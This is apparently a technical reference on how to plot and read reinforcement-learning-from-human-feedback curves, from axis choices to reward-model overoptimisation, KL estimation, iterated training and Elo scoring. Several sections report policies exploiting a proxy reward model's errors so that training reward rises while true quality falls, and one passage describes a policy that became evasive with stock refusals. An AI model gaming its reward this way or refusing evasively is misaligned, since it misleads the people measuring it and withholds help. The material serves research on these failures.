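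Some researchers plot two quantities in one panel, with one scale on the left and another on the right. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) includes such dual axes among the designs that can suggest a spurious correlation. Suppose a policy's reward rises quickly to 1.5 by iteration 500 and then slowly to 2.0 by iteration 1,000, while its KL divergence climbs steadily from 0 to 40 nats over the same 1,000 iterations. With reward on an axis from 0 to 2 and divergence on an axis from 0 to 40, the lines meet at iteration 1,000. If the reward axis extends to 3 instead, they cross at iteration 500. A reader might take the crossing for the moment when drift began to outpace improvement, but its position depends on the chosen scales. Stacking two panels above a shared horizontal axis avoids this problem, as does plotting reward against KL divergence.

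A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, which makes it unsuitable as the vertical axis for learned reward, because reward can be negative and its ratios depend on an arbitrary zero. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 looks the same as a rise from 4 to 8. Adding 10 to all the evaluator's scores turns these into rises from 11 to 12 and from 14 to 18, and the second then looks much larger. KL divergence has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful, but a logarithmic axis cannot show the starting policy, whose divergence is exactly 0.

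A logarithmic horizontal axis is legitimate and often useful, because much of the change may happen early, but it alters the apparent pace of training. On an axis from 1 to 1,000 iterations, the first 100 take up two thirds of the width and the last 500 take up a tenth. If a method gains one unit for every tenfold increase in training, its curve is a straight line, which looks like steady progress even though each further unit takes ten times as much training as the last.

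### Unequal training lengths, collapses and smoothing

Horizontal ranges can also mislead. If method A gains 0.6 in 500 iterations and method B gains 0.6 in 2,000, two panels that each stop at the end of training can look identical, although A learned four times as fast. On a common axis, A's curve ends a quarter of the way across. Some graphs extend the shorter curve as a flat line, which implies that A had finished improving, but nobody can know that without training it further. The curve should end at A's last data point, with a mark there, and any comparison of scores should use iteration 500 for both methods.

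Choosing an axis range is harder when a run collapses. Suppose a third method, C, reaches 2.0 and then falls to −15. An axis from −15.5 to 2.5 shows the whole fall, but the gap of 0.8 between A and B shrinks to 4% of the height. On the earlier axis from 0.9 to 2.3, the gap fills 57% of the height, but C's line leaves the bottom of the panel, and a reader could think its training ended there. Correll and colleagues' collection of designs includes one that pairs a detailed panel with a smaller one covering the full range. This design works well for reward curves if an arrow or note in the detailed panel marks where C leaves it.

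Smoothing can hide a collapse even when the axis is wide enough. A common method, the exponential moving average, computes each plotted point as a weighted mix of the previous plotted point and the new score. With a weight of 0.99 on the previous point,

plotted(t) = 0.99 × plotted(t − 1) + 0.01 × score(t).

When a curve is smoothed with an exponential moving average that gives the previous average a weight of 0.99, a score that drops from 2.0 to 0 for ten iterations and then recovers appears to dip only to about 1.8. If the drop is permanent, the curve shows 63% of it after 100 iterations, so the fall looks slower and later than it was. If the noise in successive scores is independent, the smoothing eventually cuts its standard deviation to about 7% of the original. The smooth line makes the method look reliable, but averaging within one run doesn't show how much another run would differ.

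Smoothing is still reasonable when the raw scores are too noisy to show the trend. The raw scores should stay visible as a pale line behind the smoothed one, and the caption should give the smoothing weight. All the methods on a graph need the same smoothing, since a lightly smoothed curve looks less stable than a heavily smoothed curve of the same run.

### Small differences that matter

Wide axes can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a *National Review* chart that plots global temperature on an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the warming trend almost invisible. According to earlier work on scatterplots by Cleveland and colleagues, an axis that is much too wide can make two variables look more closely related. That could affect plots of reward against KL divergence.

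In alignment research, small differences can matter most when failures are rare. A method that raises the share of harmless answers from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the number of harmful ones. On an axis from 0 to 100%, this improvement covers only 0.5% of the height and is hard to see. It becomes visible if the axis covers a narrower range, or if the chart shows the share of harmful answers instead, which falls from 1.0% to 0.5% on an axis that can start at zero.

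In Witt's line-graph experiments, students separated small effects from no effect more sharply on the narrowest axis than on the standardised one, which suggests a similar advantage for detection. Witt cautions that this may be a by-product of bias, because an axis that makes every effect look bigger also makes small effects look more different from no effect.

Researchers can get the benefit of a narrow range without exaggerating the main curves by adding a second panel below them. The upper panel shows both methods on a shared axis, and the lower one plots B's score minus A's at each checkpoint, with an interval showing the uncertainty across repeated runs. In the opening example, the lower curve starts at 0 and ends at 0.8. An interval from 0.5 to 1.1 around that final value would support a real advantage for B, while an interval from −0.2 to 1.8 would leave it unclear whether B is better,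 even though the upper panel's curves could look the same in both cases.

The lower panel also solves the problem of the missing zero, because 0 now means that the two methods score equally. Its axis should always include 0. The difference is still in the evaluator's own units, so a labelled bar at the side of the panel can give readers a sense of scale, for instance by showing the score gap between two well-known models on the same evaluator and prompts.

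The panel of differences can't replace the main curves, because the difference can stay at 0.8 whether both methods improve or both get worse. The panel can also exaggerate differences, so all such panels in a paper that use the same evaluator should have the same range. Intervals alone don't correct a reader's impression of size. In one of the bar-graph experiments, Witt added error bars and explained them to the students, but they judged the size of effects no better than students in the other experiments.

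### Charts read by vision-language models

Some readers now ask a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to interpret a graph for them. In 2025, Mahbub and colleagues tested ten such models on 800 pairs of charts, where both charts in a pair contained the same data but one had a misleading design. Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, stretched or squashed proportions those of nine, truncated axes on bar charts those of seven, and dual axes those of five.

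In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how much misleading charts increased the error in each model's answers. The average increase on a seven-point scale was 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models extracted the chart's data and axis properties before answering, the increases fell to 0.26 and 0.02. This method helped eight of the ten models but made two slightly worse, partly because mistakes in the extracted data carried over into the answers.

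The range and tick marks of the y-axis affect how accurately models extract data from charts. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (Song, Efat and Tavanapong, 2026) tested six models on converting charts into tables and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100, with errors measured against the spacing of the tick marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate, scored 83.0 on the standard charts. Doubling the top of the axis without changing the data lowered its score to 44.3. Cutting the number of main tick marks from six to three had a similar effect.

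Gemini and Pixtral 12B, an open model, also scored lower on charts whose axes extended below zero, as learned-reward axes often do. Gemini's score fell to 71.7, and Pixtral's fell from 67.9 to 11.2. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. If researchers publish the plotted scores as a data file, neither software nor people have to read values off an image, and anyone can redraw the curves on a different axis.

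## Rising proxy reward and falling quality

A reward curve can rise while the answers get worse, even when the axis is well chosen and the same scorer is used throughout. Training favours whatever raises the score, including answers that the reward model mistakenly overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by plotting the score being optimised next to a second score that they treated as the truth. Several later studies have copied this design.

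### An experiment with a known truth

Tracking real quality through a training run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels.

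They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It works by generating n answers to a prompt from the policy and selecting the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n optimises more strongly against the proxy.

To put the scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preferences they predicted matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

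The proxy reward kept climbing under both optimisers, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies.

The paper's appendix gives an example of the problem with the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Judged by the proxy score alone, this would have looked like a large improvement. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

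Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra unit of proxy reward brings half a unit of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

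### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues summarised the gold curves with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then the gold reward is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b depend on the optimiser and on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises early on, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation drags it down. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every proxy size, while b shrank as the proxy grew.

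The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning,

R′(d) = a − b·log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1.

Substituting this back gives a peak gold reward of b·d. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5, the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gold reward is about 1.8.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
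| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The top of this curve is broad, so stopping slightly early or late loses little reward. Between 9 and 36 nats, the policy is within about 6% of the best gold reward. But the peak's position depends strongly on the proxy. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 20 nats to 7.4 and its height drops from 1.8 to 1.4. For any a and b, the policy has lost its whole gain once its KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times the peak's.

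For best-of-n, the same calculation puts the peak at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is a stricter test than most fitted curves pass. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits GPT-4 win rates for methods that train no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fits those win rates about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

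### What an iteration axis hides

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. The slope depends on settings such as the learning rate. For example, two runs could follow the gold curve in the table above at different rates, one with d = iteration/100 and the other with d = iteration/250.

| Iteration | Fast run: KL | Fast run: gold reward | Slow run: KL | Slow run: gold reward |
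|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 1.78 | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.79 | 16 | 1.78 |

The fast run looks better on a graph that ends at iteration 400, but extending the graph to iteration 1,000 makes the slow run look immune to overoptimisation. The two runs lie on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, and the slow run has not moved as far along it.

Gao and colleagues found something close to this when they varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

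In the same experiment, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence than runs without one. Plotting only the proxy reward against KL divergence would have made the penalty appear to improve the reward-KL frontier, although the gold frontier had not measurably moved. A KL axis accounts for how far each run has moved from the initial policy, but the vertical axis still needs a score that training did not optimise.

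### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning reached the same stage at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, both while quality was rising and after it began to fall, so two methods at 10 nats have not necessarily optimised equally hard.

Some drift has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a policy starts out choosing British or American spelling at random, independently for each of ten words, and training makes it always choose the American one. Each choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of divergence, so the total is 6.9 nats with no improvement. Picking the best of 2,800 answers gives about the same divergence under the usual formula.

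That formula is

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0 for n = 1, 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues describe the result as an analytic calculation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* calls it the "conventional" coordinate for optimisation pressure. However, it is generally an upper bound, and is exact only when no two sampled answers tie, as if scores came from a continuous distribution.

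In the two-answer sky example from the start of this reference, the starting policy writes A and B equally often, and the reward model prefers A. With n = 10, the selected answer is almost always A, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. As n increases, the formula's value grows without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

The formula can't underestimate the KL divergence, because it measures the shift in a sample's rank among all possible samples. Several ranks can correspond to the same answer, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. For long free-form answers, exact repeats are rare and the formula is probably close. For short factual answers, it can place best-of-n points well to the right of their true position, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

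Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which made the two optimisers look much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher gold peak. This plot is a useful companion to the KL plot for comparing very different optimisers, provided that the optimisers use the same proxy.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

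A trained policy's KL divergence from the reference has no simple formula like the one for best-of-n, so researchers estimate it by averaging the log ratio, L = ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), over answers sampled from the policy. PPO implementations often use the same log ratio as the penalty during training, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) does.

In the sky example, when the trained policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, L is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, and the true divergence is 0.37. About 35% of the time, a sample of ten answers will contain no B, and the estimate will be 0.59. The estimate falls to 0.15 with two Bs and to −0.07 with three, even though a KL divergence can't be negative.

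Other estimators avoid negative values.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average over many samples | Ten samples, all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| e^(−L) − 1 + L | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| L²/2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The first two estimators are correct on average, but on the same ten answers one gives a value four times as large as the other. The third is biased, so more samples don't remove its error. All of these errors shift a point horizontally on a reward-KL graph. If one group uses L and another uses L²/2, two identical policies would appear at 0.37 and 0.28 nats with the same reward, and the second group's method would look more efficient.

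Language models allow a less noisy estimate because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. Brown and colleagues state that the divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A researcher can therefore compute each token's divergence exactly and add them up, so the only randomness left is in which answers the policy wrote.

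Papers report divergence either as a total or per token, so a divergence of 20 nats over a 200-token answer may also be reported as 0.1 nats per token. The choice matters when methods produce answers of different lengths. If a policy doubles its answer length while its divergence per token stays the same, its total divergence doubles, but its position on a per-token axis doesn't change.

### Reward-KL graphs in method comparisons

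*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph of reward against KL divergence to argue for a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC). Ordinary PPO training gives the policy its reward-model score only at the end of an answer. ABC spreads that score over the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each one. Over the course of training, ABC had a higher reward than ordinary PPO at almost every KL divergence.

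The PPO path had a hook shape because the policy drifted too far from the reference policy, then moved back towards it as training converged. On a hook, one KL value can correspond to two rewards, one earlier in training and one later, so "reward at equal KL" is ambiguous unless the graph marks the direction of training. A comparison of frontiers uses the higher of the two. A rule that stops training at a target KL could also stop such a run while the policy is still moving away from the reference, before it has improved.

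Both methods used the same reward model, so their scores are on the same scale. But the vertical axis shows the training reward, and in Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment, the same kind of graph showed a gain that did not appear in the gold reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed to optimise reward better could worsen overoptimisation. They saw no sign of this, but say they did not explore the question fully.

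The best evidence on quality is elsewhere in the paper, in a dialogue task where the automated judge AlpacaEval 2.0 preferred ABC's answers to those of ordinary PPO about 69% of the time. This suggests that ABC's extra reward came with better answers. But the test compares only two trained models, so it can't show that ABC is better at each KL divergence or where its quality would start to fall.

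Brown and colleagues drew their frontier differently, with each point showing the end of one training run, scored by the reward model on held-out prompts. They compared PPO with KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), which trains the model to predict the value of each next token and derives the policy from those predictions. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in a dialogue, and repeated the training with different KL coefficients.

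The two methods had nearly the same frontier and similar training curves. The smoothed frontiers fell in places as KL divergence increased. Brown and colleagues attribute these drops mostly to noise in training.

Such a dip means that some runs fell short of the best achievable reward, through bad luck or poor settings. It can't be the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues describe, because the vertical axis shows the reward that the policy was trained to maximise. A policy allowed to drift further can always do at least as well on that reward, so the true frontier never goes down. Brown and colleagues say they lacked the computing power for many repeats, so bad luck is a plausible but untested explanation.

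GPT-4o mini also compared the final answers, and it favoured KLQ at every coefficient on both tasks. This may reflect a real difference in quality that the reward model missed, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, so a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The graph shows 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

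### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. This is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its effect. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay constant, the final gold reward is

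d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

a gain of b·d·log k over a single round. In the running example, two rounds would raise the gold reward at the old peak from 1.8 to 3.0, and four rounds would raise it to 4.3. Because the gain depends on log k, each additional round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea experimentally in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected gold-model preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight seeds.

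The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and the gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. Most of the improvement occurred by the third round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

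The best recipe trained each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far. By round four the proxy had four times as much data as the first, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. Fresher examples also help on their own, because proxies trained on only the latest round's preferences did much better than the first-round proxy.

Restarting the policy each round worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that training continues from the same policy, so distances add up over rounds. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimised early and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not get above zero in rounds three and four. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because the formula splits a fixed distance into shorter stretches, whereas each of these rounds ran long enough to go past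 the peak. Still, a new reward model can't be relied on to fix a policy that has already overoptimised.

Wolf and colleagues grouped the results from all seeds into KL ranges and averaged within each range, so if only a few runs drift as far as the highest range, the right-hand end of the average curve describes those runs rather than the method as a whole. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, not only the averages. At high KL divergence, the distributions moved apart again in every round, so the two reward models can score some answers very differently even where their average curves nearly touch.

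*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution about retraining the reward model on answers the policy generates. It splits the gradient of the full problem into the usual policy update and a second term for the effect of the policy's current answers on the future reward model. A policy that accounted for the second term would avoid answers that the reward model currently overrates, because retraining will correct those scores. Standard methods omit this term. Under some conditions, the policy then fills the training data with poor answers that score well, and retraining reinforces the error.

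In their small-scale tests, this collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. That fits with Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger proxies gave better results, although the two studies used different set-ups. Gauthier and colleagues report that a penalty based on the missing term prevents the collapse, in controlled settings and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Together, the two papers suggest that iteration does not guarantee a narrowing gap, so the gap should be checked in each round.

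### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold reward, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the relationship. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

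√( min(log M, K) ).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log M, extra drift is useless or harmful because the data can't be used to determine which of the policy's rarer answers are good.

The proof treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. In the simplest case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the ceiling is σ√(2·log(1 + 2M)), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, and justifies only about 6 more nats of drift.

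In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 test prompts, with n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the square-root-of-log formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks. A plain logarithm fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy), and it fit that proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, but they separate the two logarithmic forms less decisively.

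The study's design limits what the results mean in practice. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve reflects wider prompt coverage as well as more labels. They also found each peak using the gold reward, which real developers can't see. They tested best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers to imitate KL-penalised training, but didn't train a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

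### What a gold model can and cannot stand in for

A gold model is useful for studying how a proxy relates to what it is supposed to measure. It scores every checkpoint consistently and with little effort, so researchers can find where the gold score peaks, test a forecast or check whether a proposed fix improves more than just the proxy score.

Human annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. An experiment that defines the truth as a model's output can't detect such errors in the preferences, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their study. The gold model's own scores can also be strange. In the riddle example, the proxy picked a long sentence about potholes at n = 30,000, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge".

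The gold model and the proxies may also share errors. In the 2022 study, both belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overvalues long answers, added length will count as improvement. Overoptimisation could then begin before the gold score starts to fall.

The position of the peak varies between projects, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from another project's graph. It depends on the optimiser, the reward model and the amount of data. The best-of-n experiments in the 2022 study stopped at 10 nats, while Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies fell below their starting gold reward only at about 200 nats. Gao and colleagues add that their trends may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

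A graph that shows only a rising training reward needs a second panel with a common evaluator's scores for the same checkpoints. If both panels share a KL axis, readers can see where the curves diverge. Iteration numbers beside the points show the direction and pace of training. The caption should name the KL estimator, the number of sampled answers and whether KL is measured per answer or per token. Outside synthetic experiments there is no gold score, so a few human comparisons have to take its place, concentrated on the checkpoints where the two scores begin to disagree. Without a second score, higher reward at equal KL supports only the claim that a method optimises that reward model more efficiently.

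## Preference scores that depend on the opponent and the judge

Two Anthropic papers from 2022 plot preference scores over the course of reinforcement learning, based on people's comparisons of checkpoints. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* appeared in April, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) followed in December with a new training method and new instructions for the judges. Each score on these curves depends on the policy, the other models in the comparison, and what the judges look for.

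### From choices to Elo ratings

In both papers, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once. At each turn, both models responded and the worker picked one response, which counted as a win for the model that wrote it.

The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its odds of winning a comparison are 10^(D/400) to 1, so

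P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of Δ units means odds of e^Δ to 1. The two scales therefore differ only by a constant factor:

D = 400Δ / ln 10 ≈ 174Δ.

One Bradley-Terry unit, or a 73% chance of winning, is about 174 Elo points.

To rate many models together, researchers look for the ratings that make all the recorded wins as probable as possible. If A beat B N_A times and lost N_B times, that pair contributes

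N_A · log P(A wins) + N_B · log P(B wins),

and the fit maximises the sum over all pairs. As with learned rewards, researchers have to choose the zero. In the April paper's training curves, the zero is the starting model. In *Constitutional AI*, it is the starting checkpoint of the new method. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a later Anthropic paper, sets one graph's zero at the fixed reply "I can't help you with that." A rating of +100 means something different on each of these graphs.

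That last graph also shows that scores on an Elo axis don't always come from human judges. The researchers had a reward model score answers to 65 questions, then multiplied the score differences by 174 to convert them to Elo units.

Even within one pool, the gap between two models' scores can depend on the other models. The Anthropic researchers warn that if a leads b by 2 units and b leads c by 2, a may lead c by less than 4. Suppose a beats b in 88% of comparisons, b beats c in 88%, and judges haven't compared a with c. The fitted gap between a and b is 347 points. The judges then compare a with c as often as the other two pairs, and a wins 95% of the time instead of the predicted 98%. Refitting shrinks the gap between a and b to 314 points, although the judgements comparing those two haven't changed. Researchers who add a model to a pool should therefore refit all the ratings and redraw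 every curve.

### What the Anthropic curves showed

For the April paper, workers compared checkpoints from two training runs that started from the same 52-billion-parameter model, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The checkpoints' helpfulness ratings rose substantially during training, but much less than the reward model's scores, converted to Elo points, had predicted.

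The researchers give three reasons for the discrepancy. First, the models under test wrote every turn of the workers' conversations, whereas the reward model scored single responses to older conversations written by other models. Second, the score gaps between checkpoints may not be additive. Third, the policy may have exploited the reward model's errors. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when the researchers applied the reward model to the workers' own conversations, so the difference in conversations was an important cause. Using only the reward model's choice of winner, not the size of its score gaps, made little further difference.

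*Constitutional AI* compares policies trained with human feedback to policies trained partly with AI feedback. In the new method, a model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful responses according to written principles. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model that uses helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness labels from another language model. Workers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among 24 checkpoints.

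The constitutional policies became much more harmless than the human-feedback policies without losing much helpfulness. The harmlessness ratings of both human-feedback policies fell late in training. One was trained only for helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues think it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests. The other was also trained for harmlessness, so its decline is more surprising.

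They suspect that this second policy was becoming more evasive, answering sensitive questions with stock refusals. For this test, they had told the workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. But the policy's reward model was trained on choices made under earlier instructions that covered only harm, so training had probably rewarded the evasion that the test penalised.

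The constitutional policies' lead is real under the new instructions, and one of the paper's aims was to train a model that explains its refusals. But the lead reflects both AI feedback and a closer match between the training goal and the test, and readers can't tell from it how much each contributed.

A separate measurement supports the evasion explanation. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and used it to score responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this score, the policy trained for both goals became steadily less harmful, while the helpfulness-only policy became more harmful. Bai and colleagues caution that the score may be poorly calibrated, because workers may use the scale differently.

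The harmlessness gap between the two human-feedback policies was also much smaller than in April. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, but they had also switched from MTurk and Upwork workers to Surge AI workers. Because both the instructions and the workers changed, a reader can't subtract one paper's ratings from the other's, even for similar models.

### Opponent choice and saturation

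Suppose a policy improves from 3 to 4 units on a Bradley-Terry scale. The true gain is 174 Elo points regardless of the opponent, but the change in win rate depends heavily on the opponent's score on that scale. The last column assumes 500 independent comparisons for each checkpoint.

| Opponent's position | Win rate before | Win rate after | Standard error of the measured gain, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
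| 0 | 95% | 98% | 69 |
| 3 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 7 | 2% | 5% | 69 |

Against the weak opponent, the win-rate curve has nearly reached its ceiling, so training appears to have stopped helping. Converting to Elo recovers the size of the gain, but the estimate is still less precise, and matching the precision of the middle row would take almost nine times as many comparisons. A policy that wins every comparison has no finite rating, because a higher rating always fits the data better.

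Changing the opponent can reverse a ranking even when the judge's choices are consistent. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for conversation. Policy P is at 2 units on code and 0 on conversation, and policy Q is at 1 on both. Against an opponent at 0 on both, P wins 69% of the time and Q wins 73%. Against an opponent at 3 on both, P wins 16% and Q wins 12%. The consistent policy does better against the weak opponent, and the policy that is occasionally excellent does better against the strong one.

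Researchers who compare many models often use one shared opponent, called an anchor, to reduce the number of comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that a bad anchor can lower the correlation with human rankings by as much as 0.30, an effect comparable to changing the judge. It advises against using an anchor for three or fewer models, which covers most comparisons of training methods. Researchers can compare such methods directly.

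Keeping the opponent fixed throughout training makes the points on a preference-score curve comparable. For example, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge every model's summaries of Reddit posts against the same human-written summaries.

When the opponent changes during training, a flat win-rate curve can mean steady improvement. If each checkpoint beats the previous one 60% of the time, the policy gains 70 Elo points per step. After five steps, it should beat the original 88% of the time, provided that the gaps add up. A drop from 60% to 55% would mean that the policy is still improving, but more slowly.

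Comparing each run with its own starting checkpoint causes a similar problem. In *Constitutional AI*, the human-feedback runs started from a pretrained model, while the constitutional runs started from a model already trained on its rewritten responses. Win rates over the starting checkpoint would have compared the methods with different opponents, a problem the joint Elo fit avoids.

### Ties

The Anthropic researchers discarded comparisons in which a worker was unsure which response was better. This can greatly increase an Elo gap. For example, if one policy wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60, leaving out the ties gives it a 75% win rate and a 191-point lead. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead.

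Both numbers are correct, but the first describes only the cases in which judges saw a difference. It can stay at 75% even as the two policies become more alike and ties become more common.

The rating interface affects how many ties are recorded. Lambert contrasts five-point scales, which are used in public chatbot comparisons and have a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that was used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude and forces raters to favor one response.

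Win rates also depend on how the models sample their answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares models that sample their words independently with models that share a source of randomness. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions, win rates were generally lower with shared randomness. Since this was true of both models in a pair, ties must have become more common. Sharing randomness also changed the ranking of the models.

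### Length and order of answers

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the apparent improvement comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three data sets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and measured the gain in reward within each range.

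They also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing except length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared the trained policies with the starting policy.

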